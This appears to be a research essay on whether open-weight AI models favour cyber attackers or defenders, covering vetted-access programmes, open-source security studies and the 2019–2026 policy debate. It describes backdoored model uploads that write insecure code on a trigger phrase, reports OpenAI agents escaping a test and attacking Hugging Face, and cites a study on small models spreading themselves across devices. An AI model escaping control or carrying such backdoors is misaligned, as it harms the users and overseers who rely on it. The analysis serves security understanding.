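*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, for defensive work on their own and open-source code. In June, about 150 more organisations joined from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Security professionals outside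 the group can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to use Anthropic's models with some safeguards off.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to many more people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Customers who pass an identity check get fewer refusals. Those who pass further checks can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, which can look for malware and flaws in a program without its source code. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

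In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use this looser access to GPT-5.5 in the products they sell (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). A hospital could then benefit from the model through its security supplier, without applying to OpenAI or employing anyone who knows how to use it.

Mosk's study is the best evidence of how well vetted access works. He compared the Glasswing firms with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models, before and after the April launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

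Disclosing a flaw can help attackers, because not everyone installs the patch at once. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so the lower share doesn't show that attacks fell.

Both results can be true. If a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the exploited share is 1.4%. If it then discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6%, but customers have suffered just as many exploited flaws. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not give attackers more victims, and weaker evidence that the programme reduced attacks. The programme may still have prevented later attacks, since attackers cannot find and exploit a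 flaw that everyone has already patched. Mosk could see when a firm issued a fix but not when users installed it.

The Glasswing programme left out many defenders. Firms in China and Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, could not join, and neither could independent researchers who are paid for each valid flaw they report in other companies' software. About 7,200 of these researchers and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the programme launched, researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some firms without access therefore got more help from outside researchers.

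The excluded Chinese firms could use models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, but their disclosures did not rise in the same way. This suggests that the open models of spring 2026 were no substitute for Mythos Preview in finding flaws, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is much stronger.

Even Anthropic considers its programme too small. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and by June it had about 200 partners. Defenders can also lose access to a closed model, while nobody can withdraw a model from a defender who already has its weights. SC Media reports that the US government temporarily restricted both Mythos and Fable because of Mythos's hacking abilities.

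Privacy is another difficulty. OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models if it cannot see how customers use them, for example when it has agreed to keep none of their data. A company investigating a break-in may not want to send its customers' credentials to anyone. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the Hugging Face breach, writes for the training organisation SANS that the fallback should be a model that has already been tested, rather than a process for requesting exceptions.

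Open release and vetted access thus favour different defenders. In the invented example, attackers have the fair tool, and a developer can either publish a good one or share it with selected defenders. Publishing it rather than sharing it raises a selected defender's chance of a break-in from 40% to 61%, because attackers get the tool too. For a defender outside the programme, the chance falls from 94% to 61% if they can use the published tool, but rises from 94% to over 99% if they can't. Whether publication helps overall depends on how many defenders are in each position and how much damage an attack on each would do.

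### The letter, Amodei and the hospitals

The July 2026 open letter from Microsoft and other companies is mostly about competition, customers' control over their AI and American leadership, but it also argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. It adds that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, while a few closed models create single points of failure.

In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei agrees with much of the letter but calls it "at least as likely" that broad access will help attackers more than defenders.

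The letter is right that defenders need good tools, but this supports open weights only if closed developers can't or won't supply those tools on acceptable terms. In 2026 they supplied them to only some defenders. Amodei's remedy is to test models before release. Tests can establish how often a model builds a working exploit, but not how many criminals will use it or how soon a hospital will install a patch.

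Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt, according to The Next Web. He concludes that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

His point about speed is hard to dispute, and an open model does little to change it. A hospital may depend on a manufacturer to supply an update, and it has to check that the update will not interrupt care. But attackers who use closed models can also move quickly. His argument counts against publishing weights to the extent that publishing them gives attackers something they could not otherwise get, as the release of GLM-5.3 probably did.

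Z.ai presented that model as a help to defenders. According to Axios, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered open-source maintainers a service that scans their code for bugs. Scanning will help maintainers who do not know where their flaws are. But in May, many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. They would benefit more from tested patches or money to pay reviewers.

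### Why biology may differ

The strongest reason to expect attackers to gain more comes from outside cybersecurity, where problems can be harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates can deliver it to users. A website's owner can protect all its visitors at once by changing the site.

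A vaccine takes much longer. Scientists have to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine and test it on people. Factories then have to produce the doses, and health workers have to administer them. AI might shorten the design stage, but the trials, manufacturing and distribution would remain. For some viruses, including HIV, scientists still haven't designed a vaccine that works.

Amodei expects defence against a weaponised virus to take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, which was exceptionally fast for medicine. During such a delay, having the same model as the attacker would not help defenders much.

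Happe and colleagues note that setting up a biology laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, while starting to use an existing AI model costs very little. Far fewer people could therefore attempt a biological attack than a cyberattack. But if a model enabled even one person to start a pandemic, the harm could exceed that of a great many computer break-ins.

The difference depends partly on how easily people can repair things, and some computer systems are also hard to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. An old medical device that nobody can update poses a similar problem. Publishing a model that finds flaws in such devices would help attackers more than publishing one that finds flaws in browsers, because the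 device's owner may have no defence except to disconnect or replace it.

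## Whether open systems are easier to attack: the lesson of open-source software

People who defend open models often compare them to open-source software. Publishing a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, lets attackers study it, yet much of the internet runs on published code. In the July 2026 letter, Microsoft and its co-signatories write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI may likewise be safer if more people can test the models. Research on software gives this argument some support, since it has not found published code to be less secure. But that research is about flaws in the program itself, while the main worry about open models is that people will use them to harm others.

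### Kerckhoffs, obscurity and many eyes

The argument goes back at least to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "should not require secrecy", and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble (quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver have agreed on, has to stay secret. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if its security depends on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system once the design leaks.

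Security by obscurity means protecting a system by keeping secret how it works. Its critics accept that an attacker who doesn't know how a system works will need longer to break it. But they object that secrecy also stops outsiders from finding flaws they would have reported, and lets the owner put off fixing them.

Open-source programmers added a more optimistic claim, which Eric Raymond put as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This depends on people actually examining the code. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) cites a study of the open-source operating system OpenBSD, in which the median flaw in the original code survived for at least 2.6 years. *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (Schneier, 2020) discusses figures from the code-hosting company GitHub, in which flaws went undisclosed for over four years on average and then usually took just over a month to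 fix. Schneier comments that although anyone can evaluate open code, it may be that nobody has.

Heartbleed, the standard example, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private key. The flawed code had been public for two years when researchers reported the problem in April 2014. Much of the internet depended on OpenSSL, but very few people were paid to work on it.

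The XZ backdoor of 2024 is harder to interpret. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a small compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and gained the trust of its volunteer maintainer. Jia Tan then added code that would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux.

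Openness let Jia Tan in, since anyone can volunteer, and it also let Freund, an outsider, investigate. Freund found the backdoor because he was measuring something else. Many people reading the code might well have missed it, since Jia Tan had hidden the main part in test files that look like meaningless data and had put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases, outside the public code repository.

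### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under ideal conditions, whether a system is open makes no difference to its security. He started from the observation that testers find the obvious bugs first and the rare ones later. After long testing, the failure rate is therefore roughly K/t, where t is the amount of testing and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about once every 10,000 hours.

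Suppose the developer now hides the source code, and every bug becomes five times harder to find. In 10,000 hours, the testers find only as many bugs as they would have found in 2,000 hours with the source, so more bugs remain. An attacker with the source could find one of these in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker does not have the source either and works five times more slowly, so the two effects cancel and finding a bug takes about 10,000 hours, as before.

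Closed software seems to have an advantage because the vendor's own staff can test it with the source. If they had done all 10,000 hours of testing, the attacker would need 50,000. Anderson replies that a few dozen employees test a product for months, and then tens of thousands of outsiders try it without the source. The outsiders' testing soon outweighs the staff's, even if hiding the code makes bugs a hundred times harder to find. This argument may be weaker today because it assumes that inside testers are few and expensive, and a company can now have large numbers of AI agents search its private code.

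Anderson restated the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, along with the conditions under which it holds. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent of one another, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as it is found. He expected real systems to break these conditions, sometimes to the attacker's advantage and sometimes to the defender's.

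The last condition fails most obviously. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed a bug the eighth time someone reported it. Most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch.

Bugs are also often related. Banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors of fairly obscure design, and for about 20 years few people outside the industry examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the discovery of the flaws, but the banks had not used that time to fix them.

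In another of Anderson's examples, attackers have the advantage whether the code is public or not. A system has a million bugs, each so rare that finding it takes a billion hours on average. An attacker can use any of them and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 of the million bugs and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found.

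### What comparisons of real programs found

Schryen compared 17 widely used programs, eight open-source and nine closed, choosing ones that did similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer or OpenOffice and Microsoft Office. He took published flaws from the US government's vulnerability database and checked by hand whether the vendors had patched them.

| Median across the programs | Open-source | Closed |
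|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of flaws still unpatched | 18% | 30% |

The open-source programs look better on every line, but the two differences in severity were not statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a gap as large as the one in highly severe flaws would still appear about 6% of the time. Patching varied more between individual products than between open and closed software. Microsoft had left 4% of the published flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open.

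Schryen compared only 17 programs, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference, and his finding of "no significant difference" does not show that open and closed software are equally secure. He also counted only published flaws. People disclosed a new flaw in Firefox 2 about every five days and in Internet Explorer 7 about every 13, but this may be because Firefox had worse code or because more people were looking for flaws in it. In an earlier paper, *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (2009), Schryen found shorter intervals between disclosures for open-source software in half of the comparisons and no difference in the rest.

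Sridhar and Altinkemer studied several years of data on operating systems and found that open-source developers were only marginally quicker to release patches. They advised security managers to focus on managing their software well, whether it was open or closed. All of these studies are old and cover a time when a skilled person took much longer to find a flaw than now. They are evidence that publishing code does not make a program clearly less secure, and slightly weaker evidence that it does not make it clearly more secure.

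### A game between honest and malicious hackers

Park and Park give a theoretical reason to expect open systems to do better, based on a model of who finds a flaw first. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, and the first to find a flaw in it wins a reward. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell it. A hacker's chance of being first depends on skill and on how many others chose the same system.

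The model rests on two important assumptions. The first is that malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than honest ones do, since ransomware can bring in millions, while an honest hacker gets a modest payment, some reputation, or the satisfaction of helping. The second is that examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one has a cost, such as the labour of working out how it functions or the risk that its owner will sue.

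An invented example shows how these assumptions produce the result. Suppose a hacker has a 60% chance of being the first to find a flaw in the closed system, because few people examine it, and a 20% chance in the open one, because many do. Examining the closed system costs 3. A flaw in either system is worth 5 to an honest hacker and 10 to a malicious one.

| | Expected gain, open system | Expected gain, closed system |
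|---|---|---|
| Honest hacker | 20% of 5 = 1 | 60% of 5, minus 3 = 0 |
| Malicious hacker | 20% of 10 = 2 | 60% of 10, minus 3 = 3 |

Of two equally skilled hackers, the honest one chooses the open system and the malicious one chooses the closed system. Getting past the secrecy takes effort, which discourages people with less to gain, and they tend to be the honest ones.

Park and Park prove that when someone finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed. The closed system may still be safer, because its flaws may never be found. But with enough hackers, someone almost certainly examines each system. The closed one is then more likely to be breached by a malicious hacker, provided that malicious hackers are more common among those with the most to gain. The result also holds when there are many systems of different value.

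To estimate how many hackers are enough, they assumed that one in five was malicious and tried 54 combinations of costs, skills and motives. In 48 of them, fewer than 100 hackers were enough. The worst case needed up to 4,303, because the two groups had very similar motives and the closed system was expensive to examine. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower. A widely used program easily attracts that many hackers, but an obscure one may not, so secrecy could still help protect it.

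The proof also requires that examining an open system take no effort for at least some honest hackers. If it takes everyone even a little effort, the proof no longer holds for very large numbers of hackers, though Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer in practice.

A larger limitation is that the model stops when someone finds the flaw. An honest discovery counts as a success, but in spring 2026 open-source maintainers were receiving reports of serious flaws faster than they could patch them. Park and Park think this backlog would strengthen their result, because honest hackers have less reason to look for flaws that nobody will fix, and AI may make flaws more profitable for criminals. They may be right about who finds a flaw first, but a criminal can also find a reported flaw before it is patched, and public code makes that easier.

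Their paper also uses "open" broadly, to cover promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, as well as publishing how a system works. A company can do the first two and keep its code private. The developer of a closed AI model could likewise invite outsiders to test it without releasing the weights.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

"Closed" means something different for software than for AI models. All nine closed programs in Schryen's comparison ran on customers' own machines. Microsoft kept the source code of Windows XP secret, but anyone could buy the program, take it apart and keep using it for years. An open-weight model is similar, because people have the working product but usually not the training data and code that produced it. A closed model is more like a website, because it stays on its developer's computers and people use it without having a copy.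 The research therefore compares two kinds of software that attackers can get copies of, and neither corresponds to a closed model.

Weights are also much harder to read than code. The programmers who repaired Heartbleed could find the missing check and add it, but nobody can identify the few numbers among billions that make a particular jailbreak work. Having the weights still lets researchers test a model more thoroughly, so the letter's signatories are right that openness helps people discover problems. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, goes further in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, saying that people who can see a model's vulnerabilities can also fix them. That is much less certain for models than for code, because further training may make a jailbreak work less often without removing its cause.

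A patch helps only where people install it. The owner of an unpatched program is usually the one at risk, so website owners who heard about Heartbleed had a reason to install the patch. A criminal whose model answers every request has no such reason to replace it with a safer version.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not transfer well either. An enemy who captures a cipher machine without the key still cannot read the messages, but someone who downloads a model's weights can use everything the model can do, and the developer has no key to withhold. The principle does contain a warning for closed developers, because their safety depends on keeping the weights secret, and the weights are a very large secret that they cannot change after a theft. That is a reason to protect the weights well, and perhaps to plan for losing them, but not to publish them.

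Open models differ from open-source software most in who gets hurt. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, endangered the people who relied on that software. A criminal who uses an open model to break into a hospital may not exploit any flaw in the model, and the hospital may never have used it. Published hacking tools such as Metasploit are a closer comparison for this danger. With those tools, the question is whether attackers or defenders gain more.

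Under Park and Park's framework, an AI model that is good at analysing programs makes closed systems easier to examine. If it helped everyone equally, more honest hackers would examine those systems, and secrecy would matter less. But AI does not remove the risk of a lawsuit, which deters honest hackers more than criminals, so criminals might benefit more. Park and Park leave the effect of AI on these incentives to future work.

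The lesson from software therefore mainly concerns whether an open model puts the firm running it at more risk. It is little help in judging whether publishing a model's weights endangers other people, how today's open models compare with closed ones, or whether governments should forbid the release of open models.

### The firm that runs the model

Cybernews reports a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the next year. It also says that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, says that open models carry "more risk by definition". The research on software suggests otherwise for a firm that runs one, because how well a vendor maintained its product mattered more than whether the code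 was public. The finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack is likewise a comparison of developers, not of open and closed release.

A danger more particular to open models is that the downloaded files may have been tampered with. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security warns that attackers can put malicious code into the online repositories that host models. This "poisoning" can change how a model behaves or give attackers access to the systems of the firm that downloaded it. Wieczorek thinks that firms in a hurry to adopt AI often fail to inspect what they download. He gives no figures, and his company sells security services, so his warning is evidence that such attacks are possible but not that they are common.

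The attack can take two forms. In the first, the download contains an ordinary malicious program. Some older file formats for models can run code as soon as someone opens the file, while newer ones, such as safetensors, store only the model's numbers. A firm can require a safer format, scan any other files in the download, and check that the download matches what the developer published.

In the second form, an attacker trains the model to misbehave in particular circumstances, for instance to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and uploads it as a harmless improved version. Ordinary tests may never include the phrase. The XZ backdoor was also hidden where readers could not recognise it, but nobody can read a model's weights at all, and the altered ones look like any others. The firm can avoid altered copies by getting the model directly from its developer, though it still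 has to trust the developer, as the customer of a closed model does.

In return, the firm can keep its data in-house, where a break-in at an AI provider cannot expose it. The firm loses part of this benefit if it rents computers from a host, and most of it if it secures its own computers badly. Gilbert says a business is responsible for securing the system around its model, whichever kind of model it chooses.

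Wieczorek recommends running open models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox can stop a poisoned model from copying files or contacting an outside server. But the model could still write a program with a hidden flaw that an engineer then installs elsewhere, so a firm also has to review any code the model writes before using it.

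## Warnings and counter-claims by experts and companies, 2019 to 2026

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter were answering a warning that an AI developer first gave in 2019. Scientists, executives and politicians have since repeated it about models with very different capabilities. Some cited tests, while others relied mainly on how they expected the technology to develop.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

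In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Its evidence was the fluency of the model's text, including an invented news story about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right, but thought researchers would eventually need rules for publishing such work.

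Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check claims about a model they did not have. The secrecy also achieved little, because in August 2019 two graduate students built their own model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had found that readers thought the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,800 times as many.

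### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". He argued that nobody can monitor a published model or revoke access to it. His main example was biology. Anthropic had spent six months testing models with biosecurity experts and found that the models could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably. Amodei expected that they might be able to supply all of them within two or three years.

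Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, compared publishing the weights of large models to making nuclear weapons available to anyone. The comparison was popular at the time. In *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024), a transcript from the Center for Democracy and Technology, one speaker had just heard a prominent investor argue that "you don't open source the Manhattan project", and thought this was perhaps an extreme way to put it.

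Dangerous AI models are like nuclear weapons in that nobody can easily take them back once many people have them. But models have many everyday uses that a ban would prevent, while nuclear weapons have none. A ban on models would also be harder to enforce because people can copy them for free, whereas nuclear weapons require material that governments can guard.

Yann LeCun was the best-known opponent of these warnings. He had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing its Llama models. He argued that the models of the time were nowhere near dangerous enough to justify restrictions. He also argued that successful scaremongering would leave a few companies in control of AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for that outcome. His first argument was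 about the models of 2023 and needs checking again whenever models improve. The signatories of the July 2026 letter also use his second argument, which does not depend on how capable models are.

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department reported that it saw no need to restrict open models yet. Alan Davidson, who led the agency that wrote the report, told the Associated Press that a year earlier "there was a strong narrative about risk" (Fortune, 2024).

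Some critics went further and called closed models the bigger danger. Broadband Breakfast's *Risks of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed Systems* (2025) quotes Mike Linksvayer of the code-hosting company GitHub, who thought the greatest risk was a cheap closed service with a convenient interface, because so many people could use it. He also argued that state hackers had their own tools and gained nothing from open models. His first point fits the attacks that investigators documented over the following year, most of which involved closed models. His second is weakened by the fact that a Russian state group was using an open model in its malware the month the article appeared.

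In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) replied to Amodei's testimony from three years earlier. Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the July letter. He points out that a developer can only cut off its own customers, and says that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". But some of them were customers of Anthropic, which has banned extortionists, suspected state hackers and scientists doing dangerous research from using Claude. Krikorian's better argument is that most developers of the strongest open models are outside the US government's reach, so a rule for American companies would not stop those releases.

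### Claude Mythos

People became alarmed again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos was closed, but people worried that someone would soon publish an open model with the same abilities. As Interconnects summarises the argument, the world's computer systems would not be ready in time, and many groups could then attack them. The evidence was stronger than in 2019 because Mythos had found real flaws in widely used software. However, few outsiders could test the model, and nobody knew when an open equivalent would appear.

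Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects that people had already called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves "came and went". He feared that a country that banned open models would permanently lose its influence over the technology while other countries kept building them. He also thought it unwise to rely on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure.

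Lambert still took the new warning seriously. He found the cyber risk far more tangible than the largely hypothetical dangers people discussed after GPT-4, and accepted that publishing models above some level of hacking ability might become morally doubtful. He called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models caught up with closed ones "a total blessing". The delay turned out to be shorter for building exploits, where Anthropic found in August that the open model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview.

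Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and especially good at writing exploits, but not uniquely capable. He said Anthropic had partly brought its troubles on itself by presenting the model as spectacularly better than any other.

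Those troubles began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. The first major US restriction to follow the Mythos alarm thus applied to closed models. It also showed what each side of the debate means by control, because a government could withdraw these models within hours. That is reassuring if the models are dangerous, but alarming to customers who depend on them.

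### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios wrote that the model had "erased America's AI lead". Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* disagreed, noting that Moonshot did not claim to have reached the frontier. Transformer thought K3 probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities, and British and American government tests soon found it well behind the best closed models. Transformer also expected China to reach a dangerous level within about six months. It expected Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models fairly soon, because such models would endanger China too. Z.ai nevertheless published GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

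Officials in Washington objected to Chinese models for several reasons, not all of them about danger. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over such copying. China threatened reprisals and denied that its companies had acted unfairly.

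*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to preserve America's lead. These aims call for different measures. Stopping American firms from using K3 might help K3's American competitors and reduce dependence on China, but as Amodei pointed out, it would do little to stop attackers.

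The industry letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Axios reports that Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed that weekend. By 2 August, the letter had 235 signatories (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his own position on 27 July.

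### How much the two sides share

Amodei's post and the letter differ less than the public quarrel suggested.

| Question | Industry letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer take back published weights? | No | No |
| Should the government ban open models? | No | No |
| Do open models help competition and give customers more control? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| What should the government do about improper distillation? | Use targeted legal and commercial measures | Use targeted measures to stop it on an industrial scale |
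| Do open models make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because many researchers can study them | Not necessarily |
| Who gains more from broad access? | Defenders need it to keep up | Attackers, at least as likely as defenders |
| Should testing before release be compulsory? | Favours testing but proposes no requirement | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models |
| Should the US restrict chip sales to China? | Not mentioned | Yes |

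In the post, which Anthropic published, Amodei says he is most concerned that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret" for an army and a security service. His second concern is misuse by criminals and terrorists. He writes that open models "potentially" present a higher risk of this, and that tests should determine whether they do.

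The main disagreement is about when to act. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions" (Microsoft). That approach works fairly well for a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it after the first serious incident. By the time an open model is proven harmful, attackers will already have copies. Amodei wants to test models before release, but a test may lead a government to block a model that would have done more good than harm.

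Amodei's proposal would apply to both open and closed models, but it might also affect open models more than it appears to. Suppose the government limited how much a model may help attackers, and an open and a closed model of equal ability both exceeded the limit. The closed developer could add filters and monitoring, then ask for another test. The open developer could not rely on either measure, so the rule would block only the open release. Amodei does not say in the main text of his post what should happen to a model that fails.

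In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander makes a related criticism of Amodei. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander thinks Amodei left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. He also looked for someone openly leading the campaign against open models and found nobody. Parts of the Trump administration were hostile to open models but didn't ask for a full ban, and most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

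### Princen, Clinton and other voices of autumn 2026

Guillaume Princen of Anthropic said in a television interview in Dublin on 14 October that open models carry more risk. Bergen and Mackenzie quote him in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*: "I can't talk for open models. But by definition, there's more risk with them." He added that his concern came from Anthropic's efforts to secure its own products. In November, the press repeated his claim that open models carry "more risk by definition".

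By definition, developers have less control over open models than over closed ones. This does not make every open model riskier than every closed one, because a weak open model may add almost no danger.

Centrum.cz's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic*, a Czech article, gives the most careful account of Princen's remark. It explains that he was describing what happens once a developer publishes a model's weights, not calling open models less capable. It also discusses a study Anthropic had published two days earlier on whether small models could spread by themselves through household devices and industrial sensors. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could already do some of the necessary steps, but none could reliably do all of them. The study is evidence of a possible future danger, but weak support for a claim about the models businesses were choosing in October.

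It is less clear whether Hillary Clinton believes open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones. The Cato Institute names her among those who have "echoed" that belief, but it does not quote her. In September, she said AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship to paralyse Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). She was warning about AI in general, during a debate about whether to slow the leading companies, most of whose best models are closed. Her remark is not evidence that she considers open models riskier. The Cato article also wrongly says that Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

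In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff also draws a conclusion about open models from that attack. He recounts how OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test, then says the spread of open-source AI "compounds the problem" because terrorists and rogue states will try to use it for weapons. He may be right about the weapons, but an attack by closed models is not evidence for that claim.

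In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, accepts that open-source software is often more secure than big technology companies' software. But he warns that within about a year of the interview, open models could become capable enough that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He thinks nobody can stop software from spreading, so he says manufacturers should build a permanent safety lock into the chips that run dangerous systems.

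### US policy by December 2026

In 2026 the US government exempted some open models from its new safety review, a voluntary review of advanced models before release. It did not ban open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described the exemption in August. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exemption to cover both Chinese and American models, and objected to it. If the danger from published weights had been driving policy, one would expect the review to include open models, since a review before release is the last chance to stop one.

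One possible reason for the exemption is low marginal risk. In July, Transformer described a rumoured plan to speed up approval for any American model, open or closed, that was no more capable than the best Chinese open models. Such a model would add little to what attackers could already download. But the standard would loosen each time a more capable Chinese open model was released, so the small added risks could accumulate.

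Other measures were meant to strengthen American open models or discourage the use of Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies.

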